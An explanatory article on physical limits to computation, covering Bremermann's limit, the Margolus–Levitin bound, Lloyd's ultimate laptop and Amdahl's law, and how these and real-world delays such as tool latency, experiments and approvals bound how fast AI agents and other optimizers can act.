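# Physical limits on how fast artificial optimizers can compute and act

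## What would it mean for physics to limit an optimizer's speed?

The physical limits of computation are bounds that the laws of nature place on every machine that processes information. They concern how many operations a machine can perform with a given mass or energy, how much heat those operations release, and how long a signal takes to cross the machine. Physicists and engineers have studied these limits since at least the early 1960s, mostly to find out how good computers could become. Writers on advanced AI also use them to ask how quickly a very capable system could bring about large changes in the world. The answer also depends on steps that a faster chip wouldn't shorten, which may include growing cells, building a factory or getting a regulator's approval.

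An *optimizer* is a system that searches among options and acts to bring about outcomes that rank high by some criterion. Examples include a chess program, a firm cutting its costs, and an AI agent, which is a language model that can run programs, search the web and use other software to carry out a task.

### A loop in which each stage has its own clock

Most optimizers work in a loop. They observe, compute what to do, act, and wait for the result, which becomes their next observation. AI agents follow this pattern closely. *SPORK* (2026), a proposal for making agents faster, describes the dominant design, in which the model reasons, sends a request to an outside tool, stalls until the result arrives, and then uses it to continue reasoning.

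The stages run at unrelated speeds. The instrument sets how fast the optimizer observes, the chips set how fast it computes, and the motor or network connection sets how fast it acts. How long it then waits for a result depends on what it acted on. A database responds in milliseconds, a bacterial culture takes a night, and wheat takes a season.

*Latency* is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, or between making a request and getting an answer. *Wall-clock time* is time measured by an ordinary clock outside the machine, so it includes every latency. In the web-browsing workload that *SPORK* describes, half of the tool calls came back within 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. When tools are much slower than the model, the number of rounds an agent can complete before a deadline is roughly its time budget divided by the tool latency (*Timely Machine*, 2026).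 A ten-minute budget allows about 500 rounds at 1.19 seconds each but only eight at 70 seconds, and a faster model would barely change either figure.

The world also keeps moving while the optimizer computes. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 web and game tasks in which the screen changes by itself, such as winning a live auction or steering a moving snake. When the environment was frozen during each computation, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. When it kept running, they completed 14% and 24% respectively. So slowness can make an optimizer fail at a task as well as delay it. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, and people succeeded 72% of the time, against 31.7% for the best agent. Quick reactions were not enough on their own, though. One model answered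 in under a second but passed all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks.

### One job that splits and one that does not

A computer can be faster in two senses. *Throughput* is the total number of operations per second across all parts of a machine. *Serial speed* is the number of steps per second the machine can do when each step needs the previous step's result.

Suppose someone has forgotten a password and has a billion candidates to test. No test depends on any other, so a thousand machines finish in about a thousandth of the time one machine would take. Only throughput matters here, and anyone can increase it by buying more machines.

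In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed the opposite kind of job. The solver starts with the number 2, squares it, divides by a fixed and very large number, keeps the remainder, and repeats this with the remainder for roughly 80 trillion rounds. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding a second computer doesn't speed up the work. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, introduced the idea by asking whether two women can have a baby in 4.5 months.

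The puzzle was solved in 2019, fifteen years sooner than its makers had expected. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot needed three and a half years on an ordinary PC processor, while a second team, using a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip, was on track to finish in two months. That is about 700,000 squarings per second for Fabrot and 15 million for the team. The whole gain, a factor of about twenty, came from doing each squaring faster. However, the fixed number is the product of two primes, and anyone who knows the primes can skip nearly all of the squarings. The claim that this job cannot be split therefore applies only to known methods, and a better method could overturn it.

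The same distinction appears throughout writing on AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, separates faster sequential computing, or depth, from more parallel computing, or breadth. A warehouse of chips has far more breadth than one chip but hardly any more depth.

Real projects mix the two kinds of work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to lower production costs at a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers would not double productivity within ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell therefore treats the ceiling as dependent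 on the available tools rather than as a hard physical limit.

### Bits of optimization

A speed is an amount per unit of time, so talk of an optimizer's speed needs some amount of optimization. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in 2008, in the essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by the optimizer's criterion. Find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have come about without the optimizer. Then

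bits of optimization = log₂(1 / that probability).

An optimizer sets ten switches on a panel, and a lamp glows brighter the more switches are in the right position. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and only one gives full brightness. A random setting has one chance in 1,024 of hitting it, so an optimizer that reaches it scores 10 bits. If the optimizer gets nine switches right, eleven arrangements are at least that good, counting the perfect one and the ten with a single error. A random setting has eleven chances in 1,024 of doing at least that well, so the optimizer scores about 6.5 bits.

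The score depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this explicit by including a default probability distribution over outcomes in its set-up. If each switch already stood in the right position three times out of four, full brightness would be worth only about 4.2 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* questions whether the usual definition is rigorous, for much the same reason. It scores a one-in-a-million solution at 19.9 bits, then raises the question of what counts as a million random tries. The answer is obvious for switches but not for "a cure for this disease".

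The formula does not include time. With the lamp as described, the optimizer needs about ten tries. It flips one switch, checks whether the light grows or fades, keeps or undoes the change, and goes on to the next. If the lamp lights up only when all ten switches are right, the search is blind and takes 512 tries on average. At one try per second, the first search takes about ten seconds and the blind search about eight and a half minutes. If the lamp is replaced by a crop that takes a month to ripen, so that each try takes a month, the same searches take about ten months and more than forty years. All four searches end in the same outcome and score 10 bits.

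A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised this point, objecting that the measure ignores the number of trials and how many of them must come one after another. Yudkowsky's reply to a similar complaint was that effort is a separate quantity. That seems right, and it means that somebody has to supply the other quantity. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page by researchers on the theory of agents, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as power in physics is energy per unit of time. (Yudkowsky had used the phrase for the bits themselves.)

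For rounds that must follow one another without overlap, the wall-clock time is

T = N × (t_observe + t_compute + t_act + t_wait),

where N is the number of rounds. Physics can put a floor under each of the four times. It has much less to do with N, which depends on how much the optimizer knows and how well it uses each result. A bound on operations per second therefore does not convert into a bound on bits of optimization per second unless one also knows how many operations and rounds the method needs.

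### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one stage of the loop helps only as far as that stage took up the time. Let a job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that becomes s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster share now takes p/s, so the total speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p) and stops there. Take a ten-month project in which thinking fills nine months and everything else fills one. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, the project still lasts a month, so it is 10 times faster and no more. Most of that gain arrives early, as the 90% row shows:

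| Share of time sped up (p) | That share 10× faster | 100× faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Gene Amdahl made this argument in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, a 1967 conference paper from IBM, but the formula came later. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went to data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought special-purpose machines might halve that share but were unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate.

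Measurements of how AI agents divide their time between the model and its tools differ widely. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that running tools took 54–73% of wall-clock time. By Amdahl's law, a model that generated its text instantly would finish the same steps only 1.4 to 1.9 times sooner. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found the reverse on other tasks. The model took 71–98% of the time, so an instant model would finish 3.4 to 50 times sooner. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, compared ten applications and found that the parts outside the language model took most of the time in five. In an agent that does machine-learning research, running the experiments took 90% of the time. They also point out that which part dominates in a given application can depend on whether the model or the tool server is slow. These shares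 therefore describe one job on one set of machines. Much of the tool time is also spent computing, on other processors, so better hardware would shorten it too.

Amdahl's law assumes that the stages run in sequence and that the job stays the same after the speed-up, but both assumptions can fail. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to AI-assisted chip design, notes that real workflows are not serial, since a designer can think about the next step while a test runs. A much faster thinker might also change the plan, replacing a slow trial with a simulation or choosing a trial that answers more questions at once, which would shrink the share of the work that faster thinking can't speed up. Or it might take on more jobs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the sequential share, so extra agents don't speed up the new part of a problem, but it acknowledges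 that they can complete more routine problems in the same time. That raises throughput without changing the latency of any single hard problem.

### Laws of nature, present engineering, and people

In Amdahl's law, 1 − p is the share of the work that is not sped up, and it can include both tasks that could be sped up by other means and delays that could not. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are biological waiting time. Thinking 100 times faster makes the project about 3 times faster. If the other nine months of laboratory work also go 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, including the three months of waiting.

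The same paper also lists institutional delays. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a review in each round. Nothing in physics requires the rest of that time. Journals could choose to eliminate most of it, though whether they will is a hard question.

Engineering limits fall between the laws of nature and the habits of institutions. Computers need power, cooling and buildings, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that these needs can hold back AI well before it reaches any fundamental limit on computing. Better designs and more investment overcome these engineering limits, usually over years.

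A useful test of a delay is whether removing it would require changing the laws of physics, the equipment or somebody's decision. Some delays are hard to classify this way. A researcher can't easily change how long a particular cell takes to divide, but may be able to use a faster-growing one, or a simulation if a good enough one exists. Genewein and colleagues put the speed of light, the real-time pace of experiments and the slowness of building things into one table of limits on superintelligence, and add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat is possible. One reason is that the entries differ in kind. The first four below are proposed or established laws of nature, while the other four are delays whose length depends on the task and the tools.

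- Bremermann's limit is the 1962 conjecture that no system processes more than about 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram.
- The Margolus–Levitin bound gives the least time in which a system of given average energy can reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can tell apart from the first with certainty.
- Landauer's principle sets the least heat that a computer releases when it erases a bit.
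- The speed of light sets the least latency between any two parts of a machine, or between two machines.
- Computer experiments, such as training an AI model, contain long chains of steps that more chips do not shorten.
- Observation supplies information at a finite rate, and an optimizer cannot steer by facts that it has not yet learned.
- Physical experiments last as long as the cells, patients or materials in them take to respond.
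- Growth, manufacture and construction need time, energy and material even when the plan is perfect.

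## What did Bremermann's limit say about search?

The oldest limit in that list comes from a paper about optimization, *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (Bremermann, 1962). Bremermann, a Berkeley mathematician, conjectured that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. He then used this limit to ask how evolution, or a program that imitates it, could find good solutions among more possibilities than any physical system could inspect.

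Bremermann considered a bit "processed" when it was sent over a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit. He added up the traffic on all channels and included the power supply in the machine's mass. The limit therefore caps throughput for both serial and parallel machines.

### From energy levels to bits per second

A machine can process information only if something physical represents it. Bremermann called a physical quantity that represents information a *marker*, a term he took from John von Neumann. Examples include a hole in a paper tape and the magnetization of a strip of tape. A marker with n distinguishable states holds at most log₂ n bits. Bremermann chose energy levels as his markers and asked how many bits a fixed amount of energy could hold.

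Suppose a machine has energy E to divide among its markers, and can tell two energies apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. That gives n = E/ΔE distinguishable steps. If n is 8, a single marker using all the steps has nine levels, counting zero, and holds about 3.2 bits. Two markers with half the energy each hold about 4.6 bits together. Eight markers, each either empty or containing one ΔE, hold 8 bits, and no other division does better. The energy can therefore represent at most E/ΔE bits.

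Bremermann then needed a ceiling on E and a floor under ΔE. Einstein's E = mc² supplied the ceiling, since a machine of mass m has no more energy than that. For the floor he used Heisenberg's uncertainty relation in the form ΔE × Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant. He took it to mean that a measurement lasting Δt cannot resolve energies more finely than h/Δt. Putting the two together,

bits read in time Δt ≤ mc² × Δt / h, so bits per second ≤ mc²/h.

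For one gram, c²/h is 1.36 × 10⁴⁷ per second. Bremermann published 2 × 10⁴⁷ because he rounded up twice. He first rounded c² from 9 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹ in his units, which gave 1.5 × 10⁴⁷ after dividing by h, and then rounded 1.5 up to 2. An upper bound remains valid when rounded up, and he already thought this one was generous because some of the mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and accurate computing needs redundancy.

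### What the limit allows by exhaustive search

Bremermann's standard task is to find the best setting of n variables, each of which is 0 or 1. The simplest method is to try all 2ⁿ settings. This is trivial for ten variables, but thirty variables have about a billion settings, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Bremermann imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth that had run for the Earth's whole age. Even at the conjectured limit, it would have processed only about 10⁹³ bits. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, by an estimate he took from Marvin Minsky, and a mosaic of 100 × 100 black or white cells has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

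Bremermann's 300-variable example is slightly off. He concluded that the task would be impossible even if each setting needed only one bit of processing, but the 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits required are below the 10⁹³ limit, and the Earth computer would finish in about 54 million years. His conclusion holds if testing one setting takes more than about 500 bits of processing, which is plausible for a function of 300 variables, or if the computer is much smaller than a planet.

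A problem that requires processing more than 10⁹³ bits is usually called *transcomputational*. One example is testing a circuit with 309 on-off inputs on every combination of those inputs.

If a machine processes R bits per second for t seconds and spends w bits on each option, it can examine Rt/w options. When exactly one of those options is the best and every option was equally likely by default, finding it scores

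bits of optimization = log₂(Rt/w).

Doubling the machine's mass or its running time adds one bit. With w set to a single bit, the most favourable case, the results are:

| Machine | Running time | Bits processed | Options examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer, a billion bits per second | 1 year | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 2⁵⁵ |
| One kilogram at Bremermann's limit | 1 second | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 2¹⁶⁷ |
| One kilogram at Bremermann's limit | 1 year | 6 × 10⁵⁷ | 2¹⁹² |
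| The Earth at Bremermann's limit | age of the Earth | 10⁹³ | 2³⁰⁹ |

Between the last two rows, the resources grow by some 35 orders of magnitude, but the planet can search only about 117 more bits, or yes-or-no variables, than the kilogram. *Transcomputational Problems* (2015), a post on the computer-science blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*, notes that adding less than 30 to the exponent of 10⁹³ exceeds the scale of the known universe. Thirty more powers of ten would allow only about 100 more variables.

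The same arithmetic makes the threshold insensitive to errors in the inputs. Using the unrounded value of c²/h and the modern estimate of 4.5 billion years for the Earth's age reduces the total almost tenfold but lowers the threshold only from 309 variables to 306.

### Search that exploits structure

If the panel of ten switches and a lamp had 300 switches instead, the search guided by the lamp's brightness would take about 300 tries, and the blind search would take about 10⁹⁰ on average. Bremermann's limit rules out the blind search for any machine one could build, but it is no obstacle to the guided search, which uses a regularity in the problem to skip nearly all of the options.

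Bremermann drew this lesson from biology. Even with only 10,000 human genes, each with just two forms, there are about 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one. Evolution still produced working organisms, so it can't have depended on exhaustive search.

Bremermann also saw that changing one variable at a time often fails. In his smallest example, two variables score ½ when both are 0, 0 when they differ, and 1 when both are 1. If a search starts with both at 0, changing either one lowers the score, so the search stops there and never finds the better solution. He called this a point of stagnation. In a larger problem, escaping from one may require changing many variables together. If about half of the n variables must change, the number of combinations to try is again nearly 2ⁿ.

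He proposed to get around this by imitating sexual reproduction, combining partial solutions from separate searches. He and the programmer S. Salaff tried this on systems of linear equations, but the results were not spectacular. They then tried linear programming, which minimizes a cost subject to linear constraints. The method came close to the solution within seconds for four variables or fewer, but with eight the whole population of solutions drifted to one boundary and got stuck there. Bremermann had a good argument that search needed structure, but by 1962 he had had very little success in exploiting it. He also hoped for a theory of heuristics, by which he meant any method that helps eliminate unpromising possibilities.

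Computer scientists have since found many ways to avoid exhaustive search. *Transcomputational Problems* gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which is hopeless by brute force even at modest sizes but easy with better algorithms. One can also accept a nearly optimal answer, or solve only the special cases that come up in practice. Quantum computers are another possible route, since Bremermann's argument assumes ordinary computation. For a search with no structure, though, the best quantum method still needs a number of steps equal to about the square root of the number of options. That would at most double the threshold, to roughly 618 variables.

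Some problems have no structure to find. The same post cites a theorem by Larry Stockmeyer about a class of logical formulas that fit in 640 characters. Any circuit that decides all of them must have more gates than the observable universe has atoms. The theorem still leaves open whether a small program could handle every formula that anyone will actually write down.

Bremermann thought that the difficulties of theorem proving, among other fields, "will not be resolved by sheer speed of data processing". This has held up as a claim about enumeration. At one bit per candidate, the Earth computer could list every string of 51 characters in a 64-symbol alphabet, which is less than a line of print. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are far longer, so nobody could have found them by listing possible texts. Those systems had learned from existing mathematics which steps were worth trying.

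But that learning took enormous amounts of computing, so speed mattered a lot. Bremermann expected faster machines to be "a great help", but he also wrote that for "problems in principle" the computers of 1962 were about as fast as they would ever be. That is defensible for brute force, where each doubling of speed lets a search handle only one more variable. It would have been badly wrong as a forecast of what faster computers could do with better methods.

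### Objections to the physics

Bremermann called the limit a conjecture and admitted that his argument did not cover every ramification. Its weakest step derives a rate of reading from the uncertainty relation. Energy–time uncertainty does not, in general, forbid a quick, precise measurement of energy. Physicists now usually connect it with how long a system with a given spread of energies takes to change into a clearly different state. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, lists misinterpretation of the relation among the published criticisms of Bremermann's work. Another criticism is that counting energy levels misses distinct states that share the same energy.

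Bremermann also related his limit to Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, treating quantum fluctuations as the noise. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, calls his reasoning "almost heuristic" and reports that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein soon challenged this treatment of noise. Other critics disliked that he derived a quantum limit from a classical formula.

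Bremermann's conclusion has held up better than his argument for it. In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990) counted the quantum states available to a signal and derived a bound of the same form, in which the maximum rate is proportional to the energy. If one gram of mass were converted to signal energy, their bound would allow about 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. This is very close to Bremermann's published figure, but only by luck, since his came from rounding. They considered him vindicated "to some extent".

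Their result concerns communication, however, and they deliberately left limits on computation out of their review. Bremermann's definition has the same restriction. He counted bits sent over channels, whereas a step of computation is a change in the machine's state, and one bit sent need not correspond to one change of state. Authors still confuse the two; for example, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, describes his bound as a limit on bit flips. The Margolus–Levitin bound does apply to state changes, and Lloyd derives from it a maximum rate of four times c²/h.

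Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, objected that Bremermann had ignored the size of the processor. Signals need time to cross it, and it collapses into a black hole if it is too small for its mass. Gorelik proposed replacing the limit with about 10⁴³ bits per second, regardless of mass. But this is a limit on serial speed, while Bremermann's figure is a total across any number of channels working at once. Bremermann had already reported a much stricter limit for serial machines, a minimum memory access time of about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, which he credited to his colleague W. W. Bledsoe.

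These disputes affect the number more than the argument about search. A factor of four shifts the threshold by two yes-or-no variables, and even an error of a factor of a million would shift it by only about twenty.

### Control systems and secret keys

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, made the limit well known in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which he helped found. He extended Bremermann's figure from the Earth to the universe and said that "everything material stops at 10¹⁰⁰". His example was a square of 20 × 20 lamps, which has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, on-off patterns. Ashby.info's *Aphorisms* includes his remark that exponentially increasing time "is a mathematical way of saying it can't be done".

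Ranulph Glanville, a later cybernetician, went further and concluded that nobody could strictly control such an array, because a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. Fischer (2018), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, showed that this confuses controlling a system with testing all its states. Setting 400 lamps to a chosen pattern takes 400 bits, while trying every pattern takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps. A portable computer set all the millions of pixels on Fischer's screen, each with 30 bits of colour, sixty times a second.

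Ashby seems to have known the difference between the number of options and the number of bits needed to specify one. In a 1965 journal entry, which ashby.info's *Bremermann's limit* summarizes, he considered it impossible to select one option from more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁷. The threshold is so high because specifying one option among N takes only log₂ N bits.

Cryptographers want search problems without usable structure. A secret key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and a cipher's designer tries to ensure that an attacker can do little better than test them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's. If testing a key took one operation, a one-kilogram computer running at Bremermann's limit would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ years to test all 256-bit keys. A computer with the mass of the Earth, also running at that limit, would need about two minutes,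 but it would need about 10⁷² years to test all 512-bit keys.

Bremermann's limit alone therefore does not put 256-bit keys beyond the reach of every imaginable machine. In his textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier derives a stronger result from the minimum energy needed to change a bit. At that minimum, the 10⁵¹ ergs that a typical supernova releases, excluding neutrinos, would run a 219-bit counter through all its values but leave no energy to test any of them as keys.

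## What does the Margolus–Levitin bound prove about computers?

A computer works by changing its state, and *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (Margolus and Levitin, 1998) proves a limit on how quickly a physical system can do this. Bremermann's limit instead counted bits sent over channels. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/(4E) to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Physicists have since used the theorem to estimate the maximum speed of a laptop, a black hole and the universe. The theorem holds for isolated systems, but using it to limit a computer's speed requires further assumptions.

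### Orthogonal states

A quantum state is a complete description of a system, from which one can calculate the probability of every result of every measurement. Two states are *orthogonal* when some measurement always gives one result for the first state and never gives that result for the second. For example, the spin-up and spin-down states of an electron are orthogonal because a detector that sorts up from down can always tell them apart. If the second spin points sideways instead, the same detector finds it up half the time, and no other measurement can always tell the two states apart. If we picture the states of a spin as points on a globe, only opposite points are orthogonal.

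The *overlap* of two states is a number whose squared magnitude is the probability that a system in the second state passes a test for the first. That probability is one half for the up and sideways spins, and zero for orthogonal states. To read back stored bits reliably, a computer must represent 0 and 1 by orthogonal or nearly orthogonal states.

In quantum mechanics, a system's energy determines how it changes. Any state is a combination of energy levels, and each level behaves like a clock hand that turns E/h times per second, where E is the energy of that level. Only the angles between the hands have observable effects. A system on a single level has only one hand, so nothing observable about it changes. Change requires at least two levels with different energies, and the larger the difference, the faster the angle between their hands changes.

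### The older bound, from energy spread

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm turned this idea into a theorem in 1945. Their measure of energy was the spread ΔE, the standard deviation of the results that energy measurements on the system would give. The review *Quantum speed limits* retraces the derivation. Let P be the probability that a test finds the system still in its starting state. The general uncertainty relation, applied to this test and to the energy, limits how fast P can change:

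|dP/dt| ≤ (2ΔE/ħ) × √(P(1 − P)), where ħ is h/2π.

P starts at 1 and has to reach 0. Integrating over the whole fall gives a minimum time of

τ ≥ h/4ΔE.

A system can have a large energy spread even if its average energy is small. Suppose a system has one chance in a million of holding a million units of energy and otherwise holds none. Its average is one unit, but its spread is about 1,000 units, so the Mandelstam–Tamm bound would let it change 1,000 times sooner than a system whose spread is one unit. Raising the rare energy and lowering its probability in proportion pushes the minimum time towards zero while the average stays the same. Jos Uffink pointed out this weakness in the early 1990s. The bound therefore left open whether a fixed supply of energy limited speed at all.

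### The 1998 proof

Margolus and Levitin worked with the average energy instead. Set the lowest energy to zero, and let pₙ be the probability of finding the system on level n, with energy Eₙ. The overlap between the starting state and the state a time t later is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ).

Each exponential is the tip of a clock hand of length 1, and S is the weighted average of the tips. At the start all the hands point the same way and S is 1. The system reaches an orthogonal state when S is 0, which requires its real and imaginary parts to be zero at the same time.

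The real part of S is the average of cos(Eₙt/ħ). To find out how soon it can fall to zero, Margolus and Levitin used an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

The two sides are equal only at x = 0 and x = π. Now put x = Eₙt/ħ for each level and average over the levels. The x terms average to Et/ħ, because E is by definition the average of the Eₙ, and the sine terms average to minus the imaginary part of S. This gives

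Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, both of its parts vanish and the line reduces to 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. Therefore

t ≥ h/4E.

The bound does not depend on the spread in energy. The system with one chance in a million of a huge energy has an average energy of one unit, so it needs a time of at least h/4 divided by that average.

An equal superposition of the lowest energy level and a level 2E above it has average energy E and reaches the bound exactly. The phase of the lower level stays fixed while the phase of the upper level makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, which takes h/(4E), the two levels' contributions to the overlap with the starting state cancel, so the new state is fully distinguishable from the starting one. After another half turn, the system returns to its starting state.

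### One flip or a long run

With one joule of average energy, the two-level state flips 4E/h times per second, or about 6 × 10³³ times. But it only alternates between the same two states. A long computation has to pass through a great many different states, and Margolus and Levitin showed that this is slower. For a system that cycles at a steady pace through N mutually orthogonal states, each step takes at least

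τ ≥ ((N − 1)/N) × h/2E.

| Process | Least time per change | Changes per second per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping between two states | h/4E | 6.0 × 10³³ |
| Cycling through three states | h/3E | 4.5 × 10³³ |
| Running through very many states | h/2E | 3.0 × 10³³ |

The long-run rate is lower because a cycle of N distinct states needs at least N energy levels. The lowest-energy set that works has evenly spaced levels with equal weights, and its average energy is about half that of the top level. Margolus and Levitin also constructed states in which ordinary large systems run through long sequences at almost this long-run rate.

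Published work often mixes the two rates. Margolus and Levitin's abstract gives 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule, the figure for long runs. A 2017 paper by Stephen Jordan, which later became the main challenge to applying the theorem to computers, states the theorem with h/2E in its abstract, although the time proved for a single change is h/4E. Lloyd used the faster, single-change rate for his well-known computer and noted that operations with longer cycles go half as fast. The rates differ by only a factor of two, but comparing published figures requires knowing which rate each one uses.

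If a designer divides a machine's energy among many separate parts, as in a parallel computer, both rates add up across the parts to give the total number of changes per second. The theorem therefore limits the machine's total throughput, whether the designer concentrates the energy in a few fast parts or spreads it over many slow ones.

### Which systems reach the bound, and which escape it

After 1998 there were two minimum times, one from the average energy and one from the spread, and the longer of the two served as a combined bound. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that this combined bound cannot be improved. The two-level state reaches it if the spread and the average are equal; otherwise no state reaches it, but some come arbitrarily close. Sönnerborn (2026), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*,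 listed every system with a finite number of levels that attains the average-energy bound. Such a system can occupy only two energies, and a single quantum bit, or *qubit*, whose state contains any randomness never attains the bound.

Smaller changes can take less time. *Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit for an arbitrary fidelity* (2023) fully proved a formula that earlier authors had found partly by numerical work. The formula gives a minimum time of about 4.5% of h/4E if a test for the starting state may still succeed 90% of the time. The full minimum of h/4E therefore applies only to steps between states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty.

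Ishida and Hasegawa (2025), in *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, used the bound to infer a minimum energy from gate speed. Customers who use IBM's quantum processors over the internet cannot see how much energy drives each gate. Ishida and Hasegawa submitted circuits that flipped one qubit up to 500,000 times in a row and found that each additional flip lengthened each run by 32 nanoseconds. By the bound, the average driving energy must be at least 5.2 × 10⁻²⁷ joules. Published driving energies for similar hardware range from 3.3 × 10⁻²⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, so Ishida and Hasegawa concluded that present gates work near the limit.

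This is plausible, because a steady pulse that flips a qubit reaches the bound automatically. The comparison is rough, though, because the published range spans a factor of ten and its lower end is below the minimum that Ishida and Hasegawa had just calculated. The comparison also covers only the energy of the drive acting on the qubit, which is a tiny fraction of what the chip and its refrigerator use.

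A more serious restriction is that the 1998 proof assumes fixed energy levels, whereas a computer's clock and control signals keep changing them. Hörnedal and Sönnerborn (2023), in *Closed systems refuting quantum-speed-limit hypotheses*, showed that the average-energy bound does not extend to systems controlled from outside. For any proposed minimum time of the form "a constant divided by the average energy", they found a controlled system that takes less time.

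The system has two energy levels, and the control rotates them to keep pace with the changing state. The average energy stays at E, while the energy spread is E × cot(θ/2), where θ is an angle the designer chooses. When θ is 30 degrees, the system becomes orthogonal 3.7 times sooner than h/4E, and at one degree, about 115 times sooner. The older bound still holds with the spread averaged over time.

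This speed requires a gap between the two levels of about 15E at 30 degrees and 13,000E at one degree. A cap on that gap would bring back a minimum time. The 1998 theorem also applies again if the machine is taken to include the clock, the control electronics and their power supply, because the whole system is then isolated, but E is now the total energy of that system.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

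The best-known application of the theorem is the "ultimate laptop" in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Seth Lloyd of MIT imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that uses all of its energy, including its rest-mass energy, to compute. By E = mc², that energy is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. The machine would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second at 4E/h, or 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ at the long-run rate of 2E/h.

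This figure counts the operations of many parts working at once. If all the energy went into a single gate, the formula would allow one operation every 1.8 × 10⁻⁵¹ seconds. That is about 30 million times shorter than the Planck time, the scale at which physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not yet have. The theorem alone therefore cannot be used to estimate the machine's maximum serial speed.

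Lloyd estimated the memory from the number of distinguishable states that a litre containing 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules can have. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the capacity in bits, which equals the maximum entropy of the contents in the same units. An exact calculation would require complete knowledge of particle physics, so he treated the litre as if it contained only light. Light with that energy and volume has a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin, about forty times that at the centre of the Sun, and can store 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particle changes the answer little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the capacity only tenfold. With its memory full, the machine can flip each bit roughly 10¹⁹ times per second.

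A computer in such a state would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd said that nobody knows how to control one. Errors would remain a problem even with perfect control. Each error puts a random bit into the memory, and the machine must erase it by expelling the randomness as heat. If the heat leaves as radiation at the temperature of the memory, as Lloyd assumed, a one-litre computer can shed about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second through its surface. It would therefore overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong.

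Even at that error rate, the laptop radiates 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and has to take in energy equally fast. It would replace all its energy, including the energy of its mass, more than four times per nanosecond. Lloyd took this as a strong reason to run such a machine well below its maximum speed.

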